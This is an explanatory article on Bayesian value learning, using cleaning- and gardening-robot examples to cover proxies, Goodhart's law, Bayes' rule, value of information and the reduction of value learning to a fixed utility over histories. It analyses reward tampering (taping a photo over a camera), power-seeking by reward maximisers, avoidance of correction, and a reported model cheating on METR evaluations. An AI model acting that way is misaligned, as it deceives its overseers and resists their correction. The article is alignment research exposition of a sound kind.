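# Bayesian value learning: can an AI with a prior over values avoid optimising a proxy?

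## What goes wrong when an AI is trained on a proxy?

Bayesian value learning is a proposal for how an artificial agent should get its goals. Usually, designers fix one objective in advance and build or train the agent to pursue it. A value learner instead starts with a probability distribution over many possible objectives, treats human choices, approvals and corrections as evidence about which is right, and acts on the updated distribution. Daniel Dewey proposed the idea in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning, which trains agents with rewards, produces agents whose goal is to maximise the reward they expect, and that this goal does not match human goals.

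People can rarely measure what they care about, so they measure a proxy that usually goes along with it. A system that becomes very good at raising the proxy may do so in ways that have little to do with what people care about.

### A robot and a camera

Suppose a robot cleans a flat while its owner is at work. Each evening, a ceiling camera photographs the floor and software scores the photograph from 0 to 1. The score is the share of the visible floor that is free of dirt.

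The robot is an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses what to do next based on what has reached it so far. Its *actions* include driving forward, lifting a rug and emptying the dustbin. Anything that reaches the robot, such as an image or a bump against a chair leg, is an *observation*. The camera's score is its *reward*, a number that comes from outside like any other observation and that the designers built the robot to make large.

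A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible course of events a number for how good it is. Unlike reward, which the agent receives, utility depends on what happens, whether or not a sensor registers it. If the robot's camera cannot see the dust under the sofa, the dust does not affect the robot's reward, but it lowers the utility of the evening for an owner with asthma. The *true utility* is the utility function that the designers want served, though some authors deny that there is one. A *proxy* is a quantity that tracks the true utility in familiar cases but can diverge from it in others.

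The camera's score is a good proxy when the robot is clumsy, because the robot can raise its score only by vacuuming more, which makes the flat cleaner. The proxy becomes unreliable once the robot is capable enough to raise its score in other ways, such as pushing the dust under the sofa or taping a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens.

### Three designs that look alike

The description "an AI that learns what people want from feedback" fits several quite different systems, and what each one does about the lens depends on those differences.

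The simplest is an agent that maximises its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of an action *a* to such an agent as its expected reward, which in symbols is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{r}r\,P(r\mid s)$$

Here *P(s | a)* is the agent's own probability that the action leads to state *s* of the world, and *P(r | s)* is its probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. Suppose that vacuuming has a 90% chance of producing a clean floor and a score of 1, and otherwise earns 0, so its value is 0.9. Taping the photograph over the lens earns a score of 1 for certain, so its value is 1 and the agent chooses it. This is usually called *wireheading*, which means that the agent takes control of the channel that delivers the reward. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and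 −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors so that they always report a win. The formula describes an agent that plans for reward, and training a real system with rewards may or may not produce such an agent.

If the factor *r* in the formula is replaced by *u(s)*, the utility of the state itself, the ranking reverses. Vacuuming is still worth 0.9, but the photograph is now worth 0, because the floor behind it is dirty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same change using a reward button. An agent that has to get high output from the button has a motive to seize it, however well its designers guard it. If the agent instead uses the scoring rule to evaluate each plan's expected results, a plan to tamper with the rule scores badly under that same rule. Everitt and Hutter compare the two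 agents to people facing Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers perfect, pleasant delusions. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, but the utility maximiser would not. However, somebody has to write *u* down, and nobody knows how to do that even for a goal as small as "a pleasant home".

Developers of chatbots and similar systems address that difficulty by fitting the function to human judgements. In the household version, the owner watches pairs of short clips of the robot at work and picks the better clip in each pair. The developers then fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts such judgements, and train the robot to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. This differs from value learning, even though the objective comes from human feedback, because the reward model is usually a single best fit. It does not represent the other functions that would have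 matched the owner's choices just as well, and the training treats its output as the goal rather than as evidence about the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a small example of the consequence. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may pick up length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the methods in practice aim at performance on specific skills, and researchers do not usually measure how well a system is calibrated to specific values.

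A value learner scores each plan by every utility function it considers possible, then averages the scores, weighting each by that function's current probability. It treats judgements, corrections and even the camera's score as evidence about which function is the true one. Such a robot seems to have no reason to tape over the lens, since a photograph of a clean floor carries no information about the owner's wishes and the floor is still dirty according to nearly every candidate function. But Everitt and Hutter conclude that whether a value learner wireheads, and whether it is easy to control, both depend on the probabilities the designer supplies for inferring utility functions from observations. In their comparison of designs, a reward maximiser is easy to control but wireheads, while an agent with a hand-written utility function is not easy to control but does not wirehead.

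### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In AI, Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true utility once an agent optimises it.

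Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split this tendency into four mechanisms. In their model, a regulator has a true goal *G* but can act only on a metric *M*. The regulator sets a threshold and permits only states of the world in which *M* exceeds it. Raising the threshold means optimising harder.

In the *regressional* form, *M* equals *G* plus random noise. Choosing the option with the highest *M* therefore also selects for noise that raises the score, so the option's true value is predictably lower than *M* suggests. If the owner tries a hundred cleaning routines for one evening each, the top scorer probably won partly because the light was flattering that evening.

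The *extremal* form arises because very high values of the proxy tend to occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the correlation. As Garrabrant noted in his earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

Selection alone can cause both of these. The *causal* form requires someone to intervene and raise the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. The photograph over the lens is another case. The *Goodhart Taxonomy* post suggests recognising this form by checking whether the problem disappears when one only selects cases where the proxy is already high. A letting agent who chose the highest of a thousand scores from cameras nobody had tampered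 with would very likely find a clean flat.

The *adversarial* form requires a second agent with its own goals, which exploits someone's use of the proxy to make choices. Manheim and Garrabrant retell, with some doubt about its truth, a story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Some of the four forms are much more worrying than others. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact metric is subject to the regressional form, but this form is also the mildest, because the highest-scoring option is usually still the best bet, even if it is worse than it looks. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, the very highest scores can go with lower true value. The extremal form is worse because it may not show under weak optimisation. Demski and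 Garrabrant suggest that as optimising power increases, the regressional form tends to appear first, then the causal, the extremal and the adversarial. If that is right, a fix's success on today's mild cases is poor evidence that it will work on the later ones.

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticises the scheme on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect hardly seems to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some force against the names, but the division is still worth keeping here because uncertainty about values could help a great deal against one mechanism and not at all against another.

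*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) does not study the adversarial form, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, because it considers the models in its experiments too weak to do this. It warns that its results might break down once models are powerful enough.

A test score is a proxy for ability, and in June METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, when they were left out. METR regards none of the three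 figures as a robust measurement.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A value learner updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, and most of the arguments for and against value learning are about the inputs to that rule.

The *prior* is the probability that the agent gives to a hypothesis before it takes an observation into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *observation model* (statisticians call it the likelihood) states how probable each observation would be if a given utility function were the true one. In the version that Everitt and Hutter use, the posterior probability of a utility function is its prior, multiplied by the probability of the observation if that function is true, and divided by the overall probability of the observation. The divisor is the same for every candidate. When one compares two candidates it therefore cancels, which leaves a form that is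 easy to work by hand:

$$\frac{P(u_1\mid o)}{P(u_2\mid o)}=\frac{P(u_1)}{P(u_2)}\times\frac{P(o\mid u_1)}{P(o\mid u_2)}$$

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose the cleaning robot considers two hypotheses: the owner wants the dirt gone and everything else left in place (*u₁*), or the owner wants a bare floor (*u₂*). The robot starts with a probability of 25% for *u₁* and 75% for *u₂*, or odds of 1 to 3. It clears a child's toys into a cupboard, and in the evening the owner puts them back on the rug. The observation model gives the owner's action a probability of 0.6 under *u₁* and 0.1 under *u₂*, a ratio of 6. The posterior odds are 1/3 × 6 = 2, or 2 to 1, so the probability of *u₁* rises to about 67%. If the same thing happens the next evening and counts as independent evidence, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and the probability to about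 92%.

A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero, since no likelihood ratio can raise it. The observation model determines how much the evidence changes the other probabilities. If the owner's toddler drags the toys out every evening whatever the owner wants, the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the robot should learn nothing about the owner's wishes from the state of the rug. If the robot's designers had overlooked the toddler, its probability would still rise to 92%.

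Used well, the rule can correct for a bad proxy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine options whose true values follow a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 1, and an instrument that adds or subtracts 10 at random. Suppose one option reads 10.2 and another reads −8. An agent that maximises the reading takes the first. A Bayesian agent reasons that a true value of 20.2 is all but impossible, so the reading of 10.2 is almost certainly a true 0.2 with 10 added, while the reading of −8 is almost certainly a true 2 with 10 subtracted. It correctly takes the second option because it knows what sort of errors the instrument makes.

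That knowledge is hard to get. Demski and Garrabrant point out that exact Bayesian estimates are very often impossible to compute, and that they can be trusted only if the truth is among the hypotheses considered. They also raise a harder worry about the extremal form, which is whether a prior can account for what is wrong with a plan when the agent has searched a vast number of plans for the one that looks best under that same prior. In the household case, people chose the list of candidates, the 25% and the 0.6, just as they chose to put a camera on the ceiling. It is therefore an open question whether replacing a fixed objective with a distribution updated on evidence removes the proxy problem or moves it into the prior and the observation model.

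## How does an AI with a prior over values choose what to do?

In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey was concerned with machines far more capable than people. He took up I. J. Good's conjecture that an "ultraintelligent" machine would improve itself repeatedly, and argued that the fate of human values would then depend on what such machines were trying to do. He arrived at the value learner by replacing reward with a utility function, then replacing that single function with a probability distribution over many.

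### From rewards to histories

Dewey starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised as a model of a perfect reward maximiser. AIXI begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, it treats every computable way the world might work and every computable reward function as a hypothesis, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. Simpler hypotheses start out more probable. In the notation of *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a program *q* that models the environment gets the prior weight 2 to the power −|*q*|, where |*q*| is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. Nobody could run AIXI, because it is not computable.

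AIXI is easy to confuse with a value learner because it is a Bayesian agent that is unsure of its reward function, but it is unsure about which events will produce reward. For the cleaning robot, one hypothesis is that the ceiling camera gives reward for clean floors, and another is that it gives reward for any image of a clean floor in front of the lens. Both fit the scores from every evening so far. If AIXI tries the photograph and the score is 1, it favours the second hypothesis and keeps the photograph in place. A value learner could run the same test and reach the same conclusion about the camera, but it would then have a reason to stop trusting the camera's score as evidence of what the owner wants.

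Dewey's objection to reward therefore applies however carefully the designers choose what to reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make a similar point about AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They say that trying to maximise reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators used. They want a wider class of agents whose final goals a user can specify.

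Dewey's first step supplies such a class, which he calls *observation-utility maximisers*. An *interaction history* is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations, from the first to the last. An observation-utility maximiser has one fixed utility function *U* that gives every complete history a number, and it rates an action *a* by the expected value of that number:

$$V(a)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{\text{now}},a)\,U(h)$$

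Here *h*<sub>now</sub> is the history up to the present, *h* is a complete history that continues it, and *P* is the agent's forecast of which continuation will follow if it does *a*. If *U(h)* adds up the rewards recorded in *h*, the formula describes a reward maximiser, which is how *Model-based Utility Functions* defines AIXI. But *U* could instead, for example, give an evening no value if the history includes the action of taping something over the lens, or score the state of the flat that the history makes probable.

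A utility function over histories must also assign values to those that end early. This is easy to miss with a sum of rewards, because the missing rewards count as zero. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 each turn, while another gives 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first turn's reward is multiplied by one half, and the multiplier halves each turn after that. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. With other utility functions, the designers have to decide what a history is worth if it ends early, and whether a robot tries to avoid being switched off will depend partly on their decision.

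### The decision rule

An observation-utility maximiser still needs somebody to write *U*. Dewey's second step gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions instead, together with a rule that assigns each candidate a probability after any given history. At turn *k* the agent chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k},a)\ \sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The arg max picks the action *a* that makes the expression to its right largest. The first sum runs over every complete history *h* that could follow from *h*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>, the history before turn *k*. *P*₁ is the probability the agent assigns to each of those histories if it does *a* now. *P*₁ must also account for the agent's own later actions, which the agent can predict by assuming it will keep using the same rule. The second sum runs over every utility function *U* in the pool. *U(h)* is how good the history would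 be if *U* were the true utility, and *P*₂(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the true utility given *h*.

*P*₁ is about what will happen, while *P*₂ is about what matters. Any capable agent needs something like *P*₁. In the Bayesian version, the designers settle *P*₂ in advance by choosing a prior over the pool and an observation model, which Bayes' rule uses to update the prior as the agent makes observations. LessWrong's *Value Learning* wiki page, last updated in December 2024, still describes the approach in terms of Dewey's pool and distribution.

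### A hedge and a question

Suppose a gardening robot finds an overgrown hedge while its owner is out. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to hypothesis A, that the owner wants the hedge cut, and 0.4 to hypothesis B, that the owner wants it left alone. Cutting the hedge is worth +10 if A is true and −30 if B is true, since a hedge takes years to grow back. Leaving it is worth 0 either way. The robot can also message the owner, but the interruption subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. The owner's reply is right 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true.

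Cutting straight away scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so it is worse than leaving the hedge, which scores 0.

The robot scores the question by working through the possible replies. It expects the reply "cut" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. After that reply, the probability of A would be 0.54/0.58, or about 93%, and cutting would be worth about 7.24. It expects the reply "leave" with probability 0.42. The probability of A would then be about 14% and cutting would be worth about −24.3, so the robot would leave the hedge and score 0. Asking first is worth 0.58 × 7.24 + 0.42 × 0 − 1 = 3.2, so the robot asks.

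An agent that acts on its single most probable hypothesis cuts the hedge. It treats A as certain, so cutting appears to be worth 10, while asking appears to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. It ignores the 40% chance of losing 30. A system trained on a single reward model is in a similar position if the model that best fits the judgements rewards cutting.

### Why the later distribution counts

The weights in Dewey's rule are *P*₂(*U* | *h*), the probabilities the agent would hold at the end of the history it is considering. If a plan brings in no evidence, these equal its present probabilities. Otherwise the difference matters a great deal, and *Value learners & wireheading* explains why using the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. It gives equal weight to a utility function that values delivery to the home and one that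 values delivery to the workplace, and it can find out which location is right at a small loss of utility.

Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 10, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking subtracts 1. If the drone judges every plan by its present weights, either destination is worth 5 whatever the check reveals, so checking and then delivering is worth only 4. The drone therefore skips the check, even though it would deliver the sandwich to the right place if it checked. If it instead judges each plan by the weights it would hold after the check, checking and then delivering is worth about 9, because it expects to be nearly sure of the right destination by then.

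The gardening robot would go wrong in the same way. With its weights frozen at 0.6 and 0.4, it would value a cut at −6 even after the owner had replied "cut", so asking and following the reply would score 0.58 × (−6) − 1 = −4.48. It could also foresee that after a "cut" reply it would update and make a cut that it now considers a mistake. By its present weights, hearing a reply would lower its expected score by 0.58 × 6 = 3.48 even without the 1 deducted for asking, so it would give up as much as 3.48 to avoid hearing from the owner.

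The correct figure does not require the robot to favour its future opinions over its present ones, since taking the hypotheses in turn gives the same result. If A is true, the reply leads the robot to cut 90% of the time, which is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If B is true, the reply leads it to cut 10% of the time, which is worth −3 − 1 = −4. Weighting these by the present probabilities gives 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2. Both calculations account for how the owner's reply depends on what the owner wants, which the calculation with frozen weights ignores. They agree when the reply only reports a fact about the true utility, but they can disagree when the agent's own actions help determine which utility function counts as true, as a later section discusses.

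An agent following Dewey's rule plans to the end of the history, and shortening that horizon causes trouble. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only *N* steps ahead. At the next step, the agent would plan for a window that ends one step later, which can interfere with its best plan for the original *N* steps. It therefore has a motive to rewrite itself to look *N* − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then *N* − 2, and so on. A commenter on the post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due after that. In two years his future self will be worrying about repayment, so he also wants to stop that self from worrying. The post concludes that value learners have attractive properties but "are computationally unrealistic and do not play well with approximation". Any system that people could build would have to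 approximate, so the guarantees of the exact rule do not automatically carry over to it.

### What an answer is worth

Without a reply, the gardening robot's best option has an expected value of 0. With a reply, the expected value is 4.2, ignoring any loss from asking. This difference is the *value of information*, and the robot will ask as long as the loss from asking is smaller than that. A reply that was always right would be worth 6.

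A reply is useful only if it could change what the robot does. If the owner's replies are right less than two thirds of the time, cutting has a negative score even after a "cut" reply, so the robot would leave the hedge uncut whatever the owner wrote. Asking lowers the score by 1 in the example, so replies have to be right more than about 72% of the time for the question to be worthwhile.

The prior matters just as much. With replies that are 90% reliable and a penalty of 1 for asking, the robot asks only if its probability for A is between one third and about 93%. Below that range it leaves the hedge alone, and above it the robot cuts. If the designers set the prior for A at 0.95, the robot will therefore cut the hedge on the first morning without asking. A value learner asks only when it expects the benefit of asking to exceed the penalty.

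I. J. Good, whose conjecture about machines Dewey took up, gave the general result in 1967. It says that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Write *e* for a possible answer and *V(a | e)* for the expected utility of action *a* after that answer. Then

$$\max_{a}\sum_{e}P(e)\,V(a\mid e)\ \le\ \sum_{e}P(e)\,\max_{a}V(a\mid e)$$

On the left, the agent must choose one action to cover all the answers, while on the right it can choose a different action for each answer. The right side cannot be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the answer and act as it would have without it. For the hedge, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4.2.

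Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its unqualified conclusion "clearly false". London and Mohseni (2025) say in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the agent's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its plans must be consistent over time, and its prior must be mathematically well behaved. They also cite work showing that when someone gathers information, other people's responses can leave everybody worse off. For example, a neighbour might see the robot's message, conclude that the hedge is coming down and start cutting his own side. The robot would then have done better not to ask, even if asking took no effort. Good's theorem therefore gives a value learner a reason to consult people when the consultation itself has little effect, and that reason weakens as the effects grow.

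The idea of treating values as an unknown quantity to estimate predates Dewey's paper, and London and Mohseni credit it to Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, whose models from the 1970s have people learn about their own values by Bayesian updating. London and Mohseni study a kind of learning that Dewey's rule lacks, in which an agent discovers distinctions it had not thought of. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the zest. London and Mohseni assume that an option's present value equals its expected value after further thought, and that the agent thinks finer versions of the option might differ in value. They prove that, under these and some other broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility.

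In the hedge example, the gain comes from being able to choose which side to trim. Suppose the −6 for cutting turns out to be the average of +2 for trimming the side that faces the street and −14 for trimming the side where blackbirds nest. The average is still −6, but the robot can now choose the street side and score +2. A value learner whose pool contains only "wants it cut" and "wants it left" could ask the owner any number of times without finding this option.

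### A common scale for rival values

Adding up *U(h)* across the pool assumes that a point of utility under one hypothesis is worth the same as a point under another. Boutilier (2003) studied this problem for software that makes decisions on a user's behalf. He called the quantity *expected expected utility*, because it averages over outcomes and then over utility functions, and noted that decisions based on it are sensitive to exactly how one writes each function.

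Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. If we do this only to hypothesis A, cutting is worth 100 under A and the interruption subtracts 10, while B keeps its old numbers. Cutting at once scores 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48. Asking first scores 0.6 × (90 − 10) + 0.4 × (−3 − 1) = 46.4. The robot now cuts without asking, although the preferences under each hypothesis and the probabilities of the hypotheses are the same as before.

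Rescaling every function to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best does not solve this. If the owner cannot be reached, cutting then scores 0.6 and leaving scores 0.4, because the rescaling removes the information that a wrong cut does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Watching the owner's choices may not help either. If the observation model depends only on which option each function ranks higher, A and its tenfold version predict the same choices, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. The designers have to set the functions' relative scales themselves, which is a judgement about values that the agent will never learn to correct.

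### One fixed function of histories

The inner sum in Dewey's rule depends on nothing except *h*. One can therefore give it a name and work it out for every history before the agent takes its first action:

$$\bar U(h)=\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Putting this back into the rule gives

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k},a)\,\bar U(h)$$

which is exactly the rule of an observation-utility maximiser, with *Ū* in the place of *U*. A value learner behaves like an agent that has a single, complicated utility function and has had it from the start. As *Value learners & wireheading* puts it, trying to change the utility function on the basis of the history "just gives you back a utility function".

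Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the same function for agents that learn what to be rewarded for. What they call a reward function is a map from complete histories to numbers, so it is a utility function in the sense used here. For a learning process ρ, they define

$$R^{\rho}(h)=\sum_{R}P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

and show that maximising the value of the learning process amounts to maximising the expectation of this one function.

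For the gardening robot, *Ū* fits in a short table.

| Complete history | Value of *Ū* |
|---|---|
| Cut without asking | −6 |
| Leave without asking | 0 |
| Ask, hear "cut", cut | 6.24 |
| Ask, hear "cut", leave | −1 |
| Ask, hear "leave", cut | −25.29 |
| Ask, hear "leave", leave | −1 |

Suppose an engineer gave a second robot this table as its only goal, along with the forecast that the reply will be "cut" 58% of the time. That robot would also score asking at 0.58 × 6.24 − 0.42 × 1 = 3.2. It would ask, wait and obey without representing an owner whose wishes are unknown.

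A fixed utility function over histories could therefore produce any behaviour that this scheme produces. Anyone who claims that a value learner is safe because it is uncertain about its goals has to explain why *Ū* in particular is safe to maximise.

The reduction also affects how the value learner responds to correction. It has a reason to seek evidence, since *Ū* already specifies what each reply would mean, but this reason doesn't extend to changes in *Ū* itself. Suppose the designers discover that the owner's replies are right only 60% of the time and want to correct the observation model. The corrected robot would stop asking and leave the hedge. The old *Ū* scores that at 0, compared with 3.2 for carrying on as before. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid the correction, unless the old observation model already treats it as evidence.

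Learning values can still matter even though the value learner maximises a fixed function over whole histories, because every agent maximises some function of that kind. For any agent, even a thermostat, one can define a function that gives 1 to histories in which every action is the one that agent would have chosen, and 0 to all others. The value learner does differ from a robot with a simpler fixed utility function. If utility depended only on whether the hedge ended up cut, a reply could never change which outcome was better, so the robot would never give up utility to ask. In the table, a reply can change which outcome is better, because the same cut is worth 6.24 after one reply and −25.29 after the other.

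One also cannot work backwards from *Ū* to the learning that produced it, because a pool containing only *Ū*, with probability 1, leads to the same behaviour as the pool with A and B. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from their single function whether an agent can push the learning process towards the goals it finds easier, so they examine the process itself.

Designers gain a much easier way to write *Ū* down. If the robot could ask twenty yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,048,576 possible sequences of replies, and a table with entries for cutting and leaving after each one would have more than two million entries. If the errors in the replies are independent, a value learner needs only the prior, the reliability of the replies and the value of each outcome under A and B. It can also act on values that nobody has spelled out. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling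 an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. That instruction is fixed and short, and whoever gives it need not know what the envelope contains. *Value Learning* on LessWrong argues that the approach should improve as AI becomes more capable, since finding out what people value is a research problem and a better researcher will make fewer mistakes.

That argument works only if the agent knows what would count as a mistake. The text in an envelope is definite, and a hedge owner can answer a message, but somebody must still specify how writing, replies and other behaviour bear on what people value. Dewey accepted this condition in his abstract, where he promised agents that could learn any utility function "so long as we provide them with an idea of what constitutes evidence". *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper by Armstrong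 and colleagues, objects to the same condition, saying that preference learning is not well grounded because people have to specify the process that connects facts about the world with facts about preferences.

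## What must be assumed before observations can teach values?

Dewey's condition matters because a utility function alone doesn't predict any observations. The hypothesis that there is a sofa against the wall implies what the cleaning robot's camera should show, but the hypothesis that toys on the rug are good implies nothing about what the owner will do this evening. To connect the two, the robot needs an observation model, which is a claim about how the owner's wishes affect the owner's behaviour. Dewey did not specify this model.

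Suppose two robots are identical except for their observation models. Each starts with even odds on whether the owner wants the toys left out or wants a bare floor. The first robot uses the model from the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance that the toys go back on the rug if the owner wants them out and a 0.1 chance otherwise. The second robot's model has the two numbers swapped. The owner then puts the toys back on about six evenings in ten. After a few weeks, the first robot is almost certain that the owner wants the toys out, and the second is almost certain that the owner wants a bare floor. Both predict a 0.6 chance that the toys will be back on the rug tomorrow, so nothing the owner does with the toys can show which robot is wrong. The swapped numbers seem perverse to us because we already assume that people mostly do what they want, and the robots' data do not contain that assumption.

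For observations to teach a value learner the right values, four things have to be true:

- The true utility is one of the hypotheses in the pool.
- The AI can express it in the variables of its own model of the world.
- The observation model is right about how people's values produce their behaviour.
- Where several hypotheses predict the same observations, the prior favours the right one.

### A pool that contains the truth

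*Realizability* is the assumption that one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true. If it is false, Bayes' rule can still be applied, but the posterior tends to concentrate on whichever hypothesis best predicts the observations.

The cleaning robot began with odds of 1 to 3 that the owner wants everything left in place rather than a bare floor. Suppose both hypotheses are false, and the owner wants the toys out on weekdays, when the child is at home, and a bare floor at weekends, when a yoga group meets in the flat. Each weekday the owner puts the toys back, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. On Saturday and Sunday the owner leaves them in the cupboard, which multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9 each day. The odds that the owner wants everything left in place are 512 to 1 after one week and more than 780,000 to 1 after two. The robot grows more certain of a false hypothesis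 the longer it watches, because its odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other. A statistician would notice that the errors all fall at weekends and add a hypothesis, but Bayes' rule has no step for doing that.

One repair is to make the pool enormous. Borrowing the idea behind AIXI's prior, a designer could give some weight to every program that turns histories into numbers, which would include any utility function a computer could calculate. But the designer would still have to specify how probable each observation is under each program, and the larger pool also contains many more hypotheses that no observation can tell apart. A later section discusses what happens when an agent optimises hard with a pool that lacks the true utility function.

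### Values in somebody else's terms

A pool can contain only functions of variables that the AI represents. People's values concern things such as friends, trees and illness, which people can only infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such variables *latent*. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

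Wentworth starts from two facts that are hard to reconcile. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, but they can also value things that do not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and does not just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do on this person's behalf.

In a more ordinary case, an owner asks the robot to keep "bad air" out of the bedroom. The robot's model of the world includes carbon dioxide, pollen and mould spores, but not bad air. If the robot adopts the owner's model, it will poorly predict what opening a window does. If it keeps its own model, the owner's utility function has no definite value, because one of its inputs is missing. More computing power does not remove this dilemma. Designers can improve the AI's model of the world but, as Wentworth points out,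 they cannot choose the human's.

An AI that ignores the problem may learn a function of the wrong thing. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, but they miss killings that the pictures do not show. The AI may conclude that people prefer that mass killings stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could foresee the consequences. A premodern thinker, for example, might not even have been able to fit the idea of genetic engineering into their model of the world.

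The problem would remain even if humans were perfectly rational. Wentworth models the human as a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and even this agent's choices reveal only its estimates of the latent variables, not how much it values the happiness of people its choices never affect.

Wentworth does think some latent variables correspond to real structures. Trees occur all over Earth, and studying one teaches you about the others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would probably have a concept for them. If most of what people value is like trees in this way, a capable AI will already have roughly the right variables and will only need to match them to ours. Nobody has shown how much of what people value is like this.

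### From wishes to choices

Even with the right variables, the AI needs a model of how values lead to behaviour. Most of the relevant research belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Researchers in this field call what they infer a reward function, but it is a utility function in the sense used here.

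Early work in the field assumed that people choose perfectly. Researchers soon replaced this with a noisy version, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. For a choice between options *x* and *y*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$P(x\mid u,\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{e^{\beta u(x)}+e^{\beta u(y)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

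The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the better option. At any positive β, the person makes mistakes often when the options are almost equally good and rarely when one is much better. Most reward models for chatbots are based on the same formula. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual version leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

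The gardening robot example shows how much depends on this number. As before, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to hypothesis A (cutting is worth +10) and 0.4 to hypothesis B (cutting is worth −30), and leaving the hedge is worth 0. The owner replies "cut", and the robot now treats the reply as a noisy choice between the two options. Cutting is worthwhile only if the probability of A is above 0.75.

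| | If the robot assumes β = 0.02 | If the robot assumes β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the reply "cut" if A is true | 55% | 73% |
| Chance of the reply "cut" if B is true | 35% | 5% |
| Probability of A after the reply | 70% | 96% |
| What the robot does | Leaves the hedge | Cuts it |

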